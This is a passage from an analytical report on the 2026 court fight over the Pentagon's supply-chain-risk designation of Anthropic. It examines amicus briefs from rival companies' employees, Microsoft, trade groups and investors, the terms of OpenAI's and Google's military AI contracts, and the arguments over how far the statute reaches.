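For weapons, this description of the law looks fair. Transformer points out that the Pentagon's policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had apparently removed even that requirement. A rule that a department can drop with a memo does little to constrain it. The gap is narrower for surveillance, since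 the Constitution and several statutes limit searches and wiretaps, but there is no clear rule on using AI to analyse data that the government already holds or can buy.

It is less certain whether Anthropic's restrictions were much of a safeguard. The company could not technically enforce them on classified systems, so they depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Turner wrote that even after the bombing of an Iranian girls' school, Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A contract term still limits what officials may do and gives the supplier grounds to object if it learns of a violation, but a supplier that can't see how its customer uses a product is unlikely to learn of many.

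The Pentagon made the main objection to the employees' position, which is that private companies should not make such decisions in a democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but the public has no similar control over an AI company's executives. Companies can also change their policies for commercial reasons. Turner notes that Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in February 2025.

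In partial reply, the employees wrote that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails", but that the guardrails had to exist. A law passed by Congress would have met their concern, and they weren't claiming that AI companies should have the last word. Turner's draft for Google would similarly have let the company drop its restrictions once Congress had passed substantial legislation on these uses. The employees could also point out that Anthropic's refusal did not bind the government, because the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

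The employees' point that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere is in tension with the rest of their case. It holds only if some other company agrees to sell without the restrictions, yet the employees thought AI in general needed these guardrails. If every leading developer had refused, the Pentagon would have had none left to buy from, and the companies together would have had something close to a veto. At least one signatory, Turner, hoped for a move in that direction and wanted Google to join Anthropic in refusing. The employees' reply therefore works well for one company's refusal but less well for an industry-wide one.

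The two sides also disagree about what Congress's inaction means. The employees see a dangerous gap that developers should fill until Congress acts. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that what Congress has not forbidden is lawful, and that the "all lawful uses" term is consistent with that choice. Technical evidence can show that a use is dangerous, but it can't settle who has the authority to forbid it.

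### What changed between March and June

The employees probably made few changes, if any, to their March brief before filing it in Washington in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket lists both versions at 3,282 words. Some other groups rewrote theirs for the second filing. The technology trade associations' brief, for example, grew from 2,459 words to 5,961.

The April brief made the same points as the March one, judging by MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026). The employees argued that the designation was an improper and arbitrary use of power that would harm the US AI industry, that the technical concerns behind the restrictions were legitimate, and that the risks of the two uses were "profound". The word "arbitrary" matched one of the D.C. Circuit's grounds for striking down the designation, but the argument about harm to the industry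 had less legal force there than in California.

In California in June, the employees supported a final ruling that the government had acted arbitrarily. In March, they had supported only a temporary block. Briseño reported that they told Lin about several risks of using lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. She does not mention surveillance, but her account is only one sentence long, so they may still have raised it.

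The number of signatories also changed. Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported nearly 50 without saying which filing they meant, while Lin counted 38 in August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's California docket shows no second brief from the employees up to 16 March, so the higher number may come from the version filed in Washington on 13 March.

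## Where did OpenAI and Google stand as companies?

The public record contains no brief from OpenAI or Google as a company. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation, but within hours of Hegseth's announcement it had its own Pentagon agreement that included the "all lawful uses" term. Google accepted a similar term in April and appears not to have commented publicly on the designation. The employees who supported Anthropic in court worked for companies that agreed to much of what Anthropic had refused.

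### How OpenAI reached its agreement

On Friday 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. He also told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act. But Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon that week, according to a report in *The Atlantic* summarised by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon late that Friday.

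Altman spent the weekend defending OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In a question-and-answer session on X, described by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, he admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" but said he had wanted to calm the conflict before it damaged the whole industry. He called Anthropic's designation "a very bad decision" and hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. OpenAI took the same position in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), writing that Anthropic should not be designated and that the company had told the government so.

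Altman said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to de-escalation, and that if it did not, people would go on calling the company rushed and careless. The deal did not ease the dispute in time to stop Hegseth from signing the formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March.

By then Altman had conceded a mistake about the deal's timing and appearance. In a memo he shared on social media, he wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). He still defended the agreement itself, while adding to its terms.

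### What the agreement allows

OpenAI listed three red lines. Two resemble Anthropic's, and the third covers high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI published only part of the contract, saying government rules barred it from releasing the rest. The table compares the terms it described on 28 February and 2 March.

| | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
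| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
| Personal data bought from companies | No specific term | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | No stated exclusion | No use without a new agreement |
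| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The March additions made the surveillance terms much stronger. During the weekend session, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had said the company couldn't protect against an agency buying commercial datasets. The new terms still let agencies buy the data but restrict how the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models on it. *The Atlantic* had reported that Anthropic's request for a similar guarantee was one of the main reasons its talks with the Pentagon failed. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic days earlier, which makes it harder to believe that the military couldn't accept such a limit.

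The new wording still has gaps. It covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not reach programmes that target foreigners but also collect Americans' messages. The two new clauses that OpenAI published do not include the exclusion of intelligence agencies, which OpenAI said the Department had "affirmed". The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

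The weapons term is weaker because it depends on what the Pentagon requires. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because its testing requirement cites a dated 2023 directive but its clause on human control gives no date. The January memo that Human Rights Watch described suggests that the Pentagon had already loosened its policy.

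OpenAI therefore relied heavily on technical controls. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and its security-cleared staff would be involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its data link, but a connected weapon could still receive targeting decisions from a distant server, and the filters and staff would then have to catch the misuse.

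If these controls work as OpenAI describes, they give it a technical means of enforcing its limits on classified systems, which Anthropic lacked for its two restrictions. Mulligan made this argument, and her colleague Boaz Barak said people at Anthropic seemed to have had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff".

Others were unconvinced, including some of OpenAI's own staff. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment there, called the added restrictions "window dressing". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Amodei also accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Altman appeared to respond indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Outsiders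 can't settle the argument about safeguards without the full contract and evidence of how well the filters work.

### Did OpenAI take over Anthropic's contract?

The available documents don't show OpenAI taking over Anthropic's contract, though people often say it did. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the contract terms, more carefully describes OpenAI's models as filling "the niche vacated by Anthropic", which is a fair description of the market.

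OpenAI announced a new agreement with its own terms and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer them to every AI company. The Pentagon separately cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic's two-year award was one of several, since Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) refers to Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

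OpenAI's agreement could not replace everything Anthropic had supplied. Intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, but OpenAI's amended terms exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement. Anthropic's exclusion did give OpenAI an opening, but the Pentagon also turned to other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to supply models for classified use a few days before OpenAI did, and Google followed in April. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI work, did not want the military to rely on one supplier.

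### Google as investor, competitor and supplier

Google had conflicting interests in the dispute. Anthropic filed a disclosure statement on the day it sued, naming Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Such statements help a judge check for conflicts of interest. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, but the docket entry doesn't give the size of either stake.

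Google had invested in Anthropic and would lose if the designation damaged the company. It also competed with Anthropic and could sell its Gemini models to the Pentagon, which had just banned Claude. Because Google was itself a Pentagon contractor, Hegseth's post, read literally, would have forced it to choose between military work and doing business with Anthropic. Any account of how Google's executives weighed these interests is guesswork.

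Google's dealings with the Pentagon are better documented. On 27 April the Pentagon announced that it was adding two Gemini models to its AI portal (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). The same day, according to Tom's Hardware, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

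That contract is classified, and its terms are known only through anonymous sources. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the two sides agreed the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google reportedly has no veto over how the government uses them. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On these accounts, Google kept less control than OpenAI, and its contract's language on surveillance and weapons is more a shared intention than an enforceable limit.

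In a public statement on its Pentagon deal, Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. The part of the statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) did not address Anthropic's treatment.

Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Google thus chose which weapons projects it joined, but it did not insist on a veto over what the military did with its general-purpose models.

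### Did any of the companies file in court?

The D.C. Circuit docket through 26 August shows no brief from OpenAI, Google or Amazon, and neither do the available California entries, which end on 16 March. Anthropic (2026) distinguished companies from staff in its main D.C. Circuit brief, where its list of amici begins with the employees.

There is less evidence for June and October, but a brief from OpenAI or Google itself would have been major news, and Briseño mentions only their employees in June.

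Amazon's position is the hardest to establish. Its absence from the dockets, like Google's, doesn't show that it was silent elsewhere, because companies can also object privately to officials or work through a trade association.

OpenAI's absence is more striking because it had already said publicly that the designation was wrong. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said that AI companies could have "closed ranks" with Anthropic but had let the administration play them off against one another. OpenAI and Google may plausibly have stayed out of court to avoid endangering new Pentagon business, but neither has publicly given that reason. Microsoft filed a brief even though it also worked for the Pentagon.

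### The employees' open letter

Before the lawsuit, many Google and OpenAI employees had urged their companies to side with Anthropic. In late February they began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

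The letter's signatories were trying to solve a coordination problem. A company that refuses the Pentagon's terms alone may lose the work to a rival and change nothing. If each company expects the others to give in, each has a reason to agree first. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". According to a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026), the letter was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

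It could show where employees stood, but it could not commit their executives to anything. AI companies were also divided from the start, because xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that signatories worked at the two companies but let them stay anonymous, and about half were anonymous at one point. The number of signatories grew from just over 200 on 26 February to nearly 900 by 10 March. Most early signatories worked at Google, but they were a small minority there, since its parent company, Alphabet, has nearly 200,000 employees. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed within hours of Altman's deal, out of an estimated workforce of under 10,000.

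Other appeals went to Google's management. More than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist who later signed the court brief, asking for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. In April, more than 560 employees urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such classified military work. News of the deal came out hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

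### Why would a rival's employees help Anthropic?

There is good evidence that many of them acted on principle. The open letter's signatories asked their own employers to accept limits that could cost them business, which people who only wanted to beat a competitor would not do. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She does not appear among the known signatories of the court brief.

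The signatories also feared the precedent, and warned in the court brief that punishing Anthropic would hurt American AI research. Altman had made a similar argument as an executive, saying that enforcing the designation would be "very bad for our industry and our country". Most signatories may have feared that their own employer would be next, but only Turner is on record as having warned Google about it.

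The stated purpose of the open letter and of the appeals to Dean and Pichai was to pressure management. The court brief was addressed to a judge, who had no power over what Google or OpenAI sold to the military. Turner wanted Google to join Anthropic in refusing, but there is no evidence that the other 36 original signatories saw the brief as a way to achieve that.

If some of them did, it had little effect at Google. In 2018, an employee revolt had led the company to give up its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nearly 600 employees opposed the 2026 deal, but Fortune (2026) reported that the leadership "dug in its heels". OpenAI conceded more. It strengthened its surveillance terms within three days, after criticism from staff, legal experts and customers. The timing suggests that this criticism mattered, but it is unclear how much of the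 change was due to employees.

Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, which raises the possibility that the Google employees who signed had a financial motive. No public evidence connects Google's investment to their decision.

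## Why did Microsoft and the technology trade associations step in?

Microsoft sold the Pentagon products that contained Claude, and it told Judge Lin that the designation would force it and other contractors to start reviewing and rebuilding such products immediately. Four technology trade associations made the same complaint for their members and added that selling to the government becomes much riskier if a disagreement over contract terms can get a company blacklisted. Some of these filers also had money at stake, especially Microsoft, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic and counted it as a very large cloud customer.

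### What did Microsoft ask for?

In its brief of 10 March, Microsoft (2026) described itself as a major contractor that supplies the military with cloud computing and AI, and said it had built Anthropic's technology into products for the Pentagon and other customers. It asked Lin to temporarily suspend the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts and for current uses of Anthropic's products, including in Microsoft's own products.

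Microsoft asked Lin only to pause the designation, not to rule it illegal. Its brief dealt almost entirely with the public interest and the balance of hardships. It argued that a pause would give contractors time for an orderly transition, spare the wider economy from an unprecedented measure, and let the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiate.

### Six months for the Pentagon, none for contractors

Trump and Hegseth had both given the government up to six months to stop using Claude, but the designation letter took effect immediately and gave contractors no transition period. Microsoft argued that by giving itself six months, the Pentagon had conceded that an orderly switch takes time.

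Contractors would have to check which of their Pentagon contracts involved delivering Claude or using it to do the work. If Claude was embedded in a product, they would have to buy a replacement for Claude, redesign the product, and confirm that the new version still met the contract. If nothing could replace Claude, they would need the Pentagon to change the contract or grant a waiver. Microsoft warned that this could delay the Pentagon's purchases of information technology for the systems the designation covered, and could hamper American troops "at a critical point in time".

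Contractors also didn't know how far the ban went. Section 3252 concerns national security systems, but these include some systems that contractors run. Microsoft feared that officials could read the designation as banning any product that merely gave users access to Claude. It also asked whether a supplier could still use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract, and how other agencies would interpret the ban.

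Microsoft was right about the letter, but it left out a memo that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had issued a few days earlier. According to TechNet's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the four associations filed in June, Davies also gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had fully complied with the ban. Contractors formally had about as long as the Pentagon did, but the associations said that in practice the Pentagon was making their members start within days or weeks. Davies had also ruled out waivers and reserved temporary exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

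### An example of a contractor that uses Claude

Suppose a company sells the Army software for planning vehicle repairs, and the software is part of a military command system. Claude reads the mechanics' notes and suggests which parts to order. The company's engineers wrote some of the other code with Claude Code. The software also relies on an open-source library whose volunteer maintainer may have used Claude Code too. The company's marketing staff use Claude to advertise a civilian version.

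The table shows what the company could have concluded about each use in early March and what changed after the government's lawyer made concessions at the hearing on 24 March.

| Use of Claude | Early March | After 24 March, under Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude suggests parts inside the Army's software | Barred | Barred |
| Engineers write the Army's software with Claude Code | Unclear | Allowed on a general licence |
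| An outside volunteer used Claude Code on a library | Unclear | Apparently allowed |
| Marketing staff use Claude for the civilian version | Barred, if Hegseth's post was binding | Allowed |

Most of the expense would come from replacing Claude inside the product. The company would have to choose another AI model, adapt the software to it, and test it on old repair notes to check that it suggested the right parts. It might then need a new security review and the Army's agreement to the changed product. TechNet and the other associations said that replacing Anthropic's models would take some members at least six months. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. If the 180 days ran from the date of the memo, a company notified on the last day would have had 150 days left, or about five months.

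Keeping the other uses would cost the company much less after the hearing, but in early March it had to plan for losing them too. Some risk remained even after the hearing, because the lawyer's statement about Claude Code applied to the Section 3252 designation, while the separate Section 4713 designation covered ordinary information technology.

### The Acronis precedent

Microsoft said the government had never publicly taken such "drastic action" against an American company. The only public precedent it cited involved Acronis, a software company based in Switzerland. In July 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence barred intelligence agencies from using Acronis products. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then extended the ban to all agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD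 fight*.

That article treats Acronis as an earlier target of the same statute. Microsoft more carefully cited the Acronis order under Section 1323 of Title 41, which it called a related authority. Section 1323 belongs to the same 2018 supply chain law as Section 4713, so the Acronis order is a closer precedent for the designation in the D.C. Circuit case than for the one Microsoft asked Lin to suspend.

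The comparison is good evidence that the designation was unusual but much weaker evidence that it was illegal, because a single public order hardly establishes a practice. There may also have been secret orders, since Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses. That is presumably why Microsoft referred only to public cases.

Microsoft's more practical point was about future business. Companies build products out of one another's services, and until March they had no reason to think the government might suddenly ban an American supplier it had long accepted. Now they had to plan for that. Microsoft predicted that some would avoid government work altogether, and that the government would lose access to good technology as a result. Like the OpenAI and Google employees' warning about research, this was a forecast, and Microsoft named no company that had pulled out.

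### What did Microsoft leave out?

Microsoft called the matter a "contract dispute" and made no First Amendment argument. In *Microsoft's Anthropic Brief Is About More Than AI*, Posner credits Microsoft and others with arguing that the government can't brand a company a security threat for raising concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other amici did argue this, but Microsoft never accused the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic for its speech.

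Microsoft also supported Anthropic's two restrictions less fully than GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported. GeekWire said Microsoft aligned itself with Anthropic on both. Microsoft did say that AI should not conduct mass surveillance, but on weapons it said only that AI should not "start a war without human control". Anthropic's restriction covers far more, including a drone that picks out and kills someone in a war already under way.

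Microsoft hasn't explained this caution, but a large Pentagon supplier has an obvious reason not to accuse its customer of violating the Constitution. Microsoft also quoted the administration's own AI plan and argued that the designation endangered the industry the administration was trying to promote.

Microsoft called the possibility of a settlement the most important reason for a pause. It said that the two sides appeared to agree on core issues, and it cited OpenAI's new agreement as a sign that the Pentagon would negotiate. This was rather optimistic. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic refused, so its agreement didn't show that Anthropic could get terms it would sign. The trade associations pointed out to Lin that Trump had said in April that a deal with Anthropic was "possible", but the two sides were still in court that autumn.

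### Did Microsoft file again?

Microsoft filed in California again on 13 March, the day after Lin accepted its first brief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This was probably the formal filing of that brief. By then Lin had moved straight to considering a preliminary injunction, so the quick pause Microsoft had asked for was no longer available.

No later brief from Microsoft is known. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse record of the D.C. Circuit case lists none through 26 August, but Microsoft may have been among the unnamed private companies that filed in California in June.

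### What did the trade associations add?

The four associations were TechNet (a network of technology executives), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). In a statement on 16 March, TechNet (2026) described them as representing "the entire technology sector". That is an exaggeration, but together they have hundreds of members.

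Microsoft had mostly asked for time, but the associations were more worried about the rules of government purchasing, a concern that applies even to companies that have never used Claude. In their first California brief, which TechNet quoted in an announcement, they said the government's access to advanced technology depends on giving companies "stable rules, predictable terms" and established ways to settle disputes. They argued that if the government can blacklist a supplier over a contract disagreement, the whole purchasing system becomes "contingent on political favor".

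They made the point most fully by citing the law on commercial products. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy products already on the market whenever practicable. This saves the government the time and money it would spend designing its own, and lets the seller offer roughly the same product and terms it offers everyone else. Claude came with a usage policy, as many software products do. In their April brief to the D.C. Circuit, quoted by TechNet, the associations objected that the Pentagon had turned a dispute about such terms into a supply chain risk "that affects the entire industry".

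The preference for commercial products doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept every seller's terms, as the associations acknowledged in June when they wrote that the government may contract "on whatever terms it prefers". They objected to what happened after the refusal. A seller can accept losing a sale over its terms, but if keeping them could get it labelled a security threat, it may drop them or stop offering the product to the government.

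TechNet and the others also compared the designation to debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding an unreliable contractor from government work. An agency must tell a company why it wants to debar it, let it respond, and give a written decision, and regulations forbid using debarment as punishment. The associations argued that the designation shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work without those protections. The government replied that Section 3252 requires no hearing beforehand, that Anthropic could seek reconsideration within 30 days or go to court, and that the company could still practise its trade. The government was right that the statute does not require advance notice, but this also shows why contractors were alarmed. If the Pentagon can get most of the effect of debarment through Section 3252, the debarment rules protect them much less.

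By June the associations could also explain in more detail why contractors found Claude so hard to remove. Their members used it to write code, to check whether products met government security standards, and to find and fix vulnerabilities. Once engineers have mixed Claude's code into a product, they often can't tell which lines it wrote. Removing Claude could therefore mean rebuilding a product and going without a security tool until the company found another that worked as well.

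The associations blamed these costs on the Section 3252 designation, but at least some of the compliance work their members were doing in June was probably due to the Section 4713 designation. Lin's preliminary injunction against the Section 3252 designation had taken effect in April, while the Section 4713 designation, which she had no power to review, remained in force.

The associations also included a short First Amendment section in the June brief. They argued that their members express themselves through their products and choice of partners, and that the government may not retaliate against a company for its views. Microsoft had avoided that subject in its March brief, even though the same law firm wrote both.

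### Why were small developers worried?

The app developers' group, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), argued that small companies might find it impossible to comply at all. Its June brief gives several examples, which it says reflect common situations among its members:

- A two-person startup sells logistics software to a large defence contractor and wrote all its testing software with Claude Code.
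- A defence contractor's developer relies on more than 800 open-source packages and can't know which of their maintainers used Claude Code.
- A supplier manages its projects with an online tool whose maker rebuilt the interface with Claude Code.

Nothing in finished software shows that Claude helped write it, because AI-written code is plain text like any other code. A company can stop using Claude, but it has no way to search the software it buys for code Claude helped write. ACT said that no tool exists to find such code, much less remove it from software already in use.

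The government's concession on Claude Code in March addressed much of these concerns, because it left the startup and the volunteer maintainers with little to fear from the Section 3252 designation. ACT acknowledged that the government had said Hegseth's post had no legal effect, but did not discuss the concession on Claude Code.

ACT's better argument was that a large contractor with valuable Pentagon business might "assume the worst" and drop a small supplier that uses Claude, whether or not the law requires it. A government lawyer's statement in court does little to prevent this, because the contractor loses almost nothing by being too careful. Small companies also lack the lawyers to reassure the contractor. Some might have to keep separate production lines with and without Claude, and ACT feared that others would stick to outdated tools that officials were unlikely to ban.

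ACT also compared the designation with how the government treated a communications equipment maker that Congress restricted in 2018. Regulators spent years on further rules and asked for public comments in 2020 and 2022. The comparison shows that the government can handle a supply chain risk more slowly and openly, but not that the Pentagon had to do so here, since Congress and the regulators were using different powers from the Pentagon's.

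### What did the investors add?

The Freedom Economy Business Association filed a joint brief with a group calling itself "values-led investors". In March the group included the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and Mission Driven Finance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility had joined by April, when the brief grew from 2,449 words to 3,125.

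These investors argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under both the statute and the Constitution, according to a summary of their April brief by the legal directory Chambers (2026). Other amici made that argument in more detail. The investors mainly added a different kind of filer, one that did not supply the Pentagon and would not have to rebuild anything. They had an interest in the principle because they choose companies partly for their ethical commitments and need those companies to be able to keep them. If the government can punish a company for refusing to drop a safety restriction, such commitments become a financial risk for its investors.

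### Were they protecting their own money?

Microsoft had large business interests in Anthropic to protect. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, with the amount reaching up to $5 billion according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork, a workplace product built on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the day before it filed its brief.

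If the designation drove away Anthropic's customers, Microsoft's investment would be worth less, and Anthropic might struggle to pay for its Azure computing. Business customers with military contracts might also hesitate to buy a Microsoft product containing Claude. In its brief, Microsoft disclosed "a close business relationship" with Anthropic and said it used Anthropic's technology. It did not mention the investment or the Azure deal, so a judge who read only the brief would have underestimated Microsoft's interest.

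However, money alone does not explain who filed. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), almost fifteen times the maximum Microsoft had agreed to invest. Yet Amazon filed no known brief in its own name, and GeekWire reported in March that Amazon had said nothing publicly about the case. Microsoft also took a risk by opposing one of its most important customers. The *New York Times* newsletter DealBook called its brief "a remarkable act" at a time when most large companies were avoiding fights with the White House. Microsoft had more experience than most companies in opposing an administration, having fought the first Trump administration at the Supreme Court over protections for immigrants who arrived as children.

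The trade associations' interests are harder to trace because their June brief did not list their members. Google and Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic but did not file briefs of their own, have long belonged to CCIA, so the associations were speaking partly for them. One question the associations raised, whether a cloud platform with military customers could keep offering Claude to everyone else, is especially relevant to those two companies. The associations stated that nobody other than themselves, their members and their lawyers had paid for the brief. That statement rules out secret funding by Anthropic, unless Anthropic was a member, but it doesn't show which members paid or whether any objected.

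ACT's funding raises a similar problem. ACT presents itself as a voice for small developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its money. ACT declared that no outsider had contributed money for this brief. Both statements can be true, because the disclosure rule does not cover a group's general funding. There is no sign that Apple influenced the brief, and the burdens ACT described would fall on small companies regardless of who funds the group.

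Contractors know better than anyone else how a ban on Claude would affect them, which is the best reply to the charge of self-interest. Anthropic can't inspect its customers' products, and the Pentagon had little reason to look for harm that would count against its decision. Affected companies nearly always have an interest in the outcome, so a judge who ignored them would learn very little about the harm.

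That reply would be more convincing if the companies had given more detail. Microsoft named no product it would have to rebuild and gave no figure for the cost. The associations' estimate of at least six months came from unnamed members, and ACT's examples were anonymous. None of this was sworn evidence that the government's lawyers could test. Anthropic had attached the designation letter to its complaint, so Lin could confirm that it gave contractors no transition period, but she had only the filers' word for the size of the costs.

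## Was a security power used for something it was not made for?

Five groups of amici argued that Congress had not given the Pentagon the power to make the designation, or that the Pentagon had skipped the steps Congress required. In their view, Sections 3252 and 4713 exist to keep saboteurs out of government systems, and Anthropic had only bargained openly over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The government answered that a supplier able to restrict or alter an AI model in wartime is a danger to military operations, and that judges should defer to the Secretary of War on how serious that danger is.

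### What did Congress mean by a supply chain risk?

Alan Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, wrote his brief about the limits of the Secretary's power. He had already published much of the argument with Michael Endrias, a law student. On 2 March, a week before Anthropic sued, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, explained why they thought Section 3252 could not cover the company. Their reasoning runs as follows:

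1. The statute concerns a risk from an "adversary". Congress did not define the word, but it appears alongside "sabotage", "subvert" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it means someone acting with hostile intent.
2. Those verbs describe covert attacks, such as a hidden backdoor or a compromised component. They do not describe a contract term that the buyer has read.
3. "Deny" and "disrupt" appear only in the part of the definition about what the attack is for. A supplier that denies the military some use of its product is not a supply chain risk unless it does so by sabotage or something similar.
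4. Section 3252 gives the targeted company no notice and no chance to respond. Congress would hardly have offered so little protection if it had American companies in mind, since they have a constitutional right to due process. Judges also prefer readings that avoid constitutional problems.
5. The Senate Armed Services Committee explained the provision as a response to the "globalization" of the technology supply chain, which points to foreign threats.
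6. Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon knew about its restrictions when it signed the contract in 2025. The statute therefore does not reach it.

In a court filing, Rozenshtein wrote that the statute's "threat model bears no resemblance to the circumstances of this case", Lima-Strong and Hendrix reported. He said Congress was mainly worried about covert threats, not suppliers negotiating in "good faith". In June, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (2026) also relied on the plain meaning of Section 3252.

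The point about "deny" and "disrupt" is the hardest to answer because it follows from the grammar of the definition. If denying the military a use met the definition, so would limiting the number of users or refusing to sell. Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that the statute would then cover "any vendor limitation the Pentagon dislikes".

The emphasis on secrecy is less well supported, because neither definition mentions secrecy and sabotage can happen in the open. A supplier that publicly shut down an air defence system during an attack would surely have sabotaged it. The verbs do suggest hostile intent, however. Anthropic's openness is good evidence that it had none, since saboteurs rarely disclose their plans in a contract, but openness is not a separate legal defence.

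The statutes' legislative history also has limited value. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that when Congress debated the 2018 law, it was concerned with companies under foreign influence, such as Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. But a law can reach further than the problem that prompted it, and judges disagree about how much legislative history should count. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, recalls Justice Elena Kagan comparing such history to extra icing on a frosted cake, but adds that justices of different outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

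Much of this reasoning was weaker in the D.C. Circuit case, because Section 4713 does not mention an adversary. The argument from procedure may even have hurt Anthropic. If Congress included few protections in Section 3252 because it expected foreign targets, then the notice and court review in Section 4713 suggest that it expected some American ones. Rozenshtein could still rely on the verbs, which are similar in both statutes. Anthropic relied on them too, citing the *Oxford English Dictionary* on "sabotage", "malice" and "manipulation".

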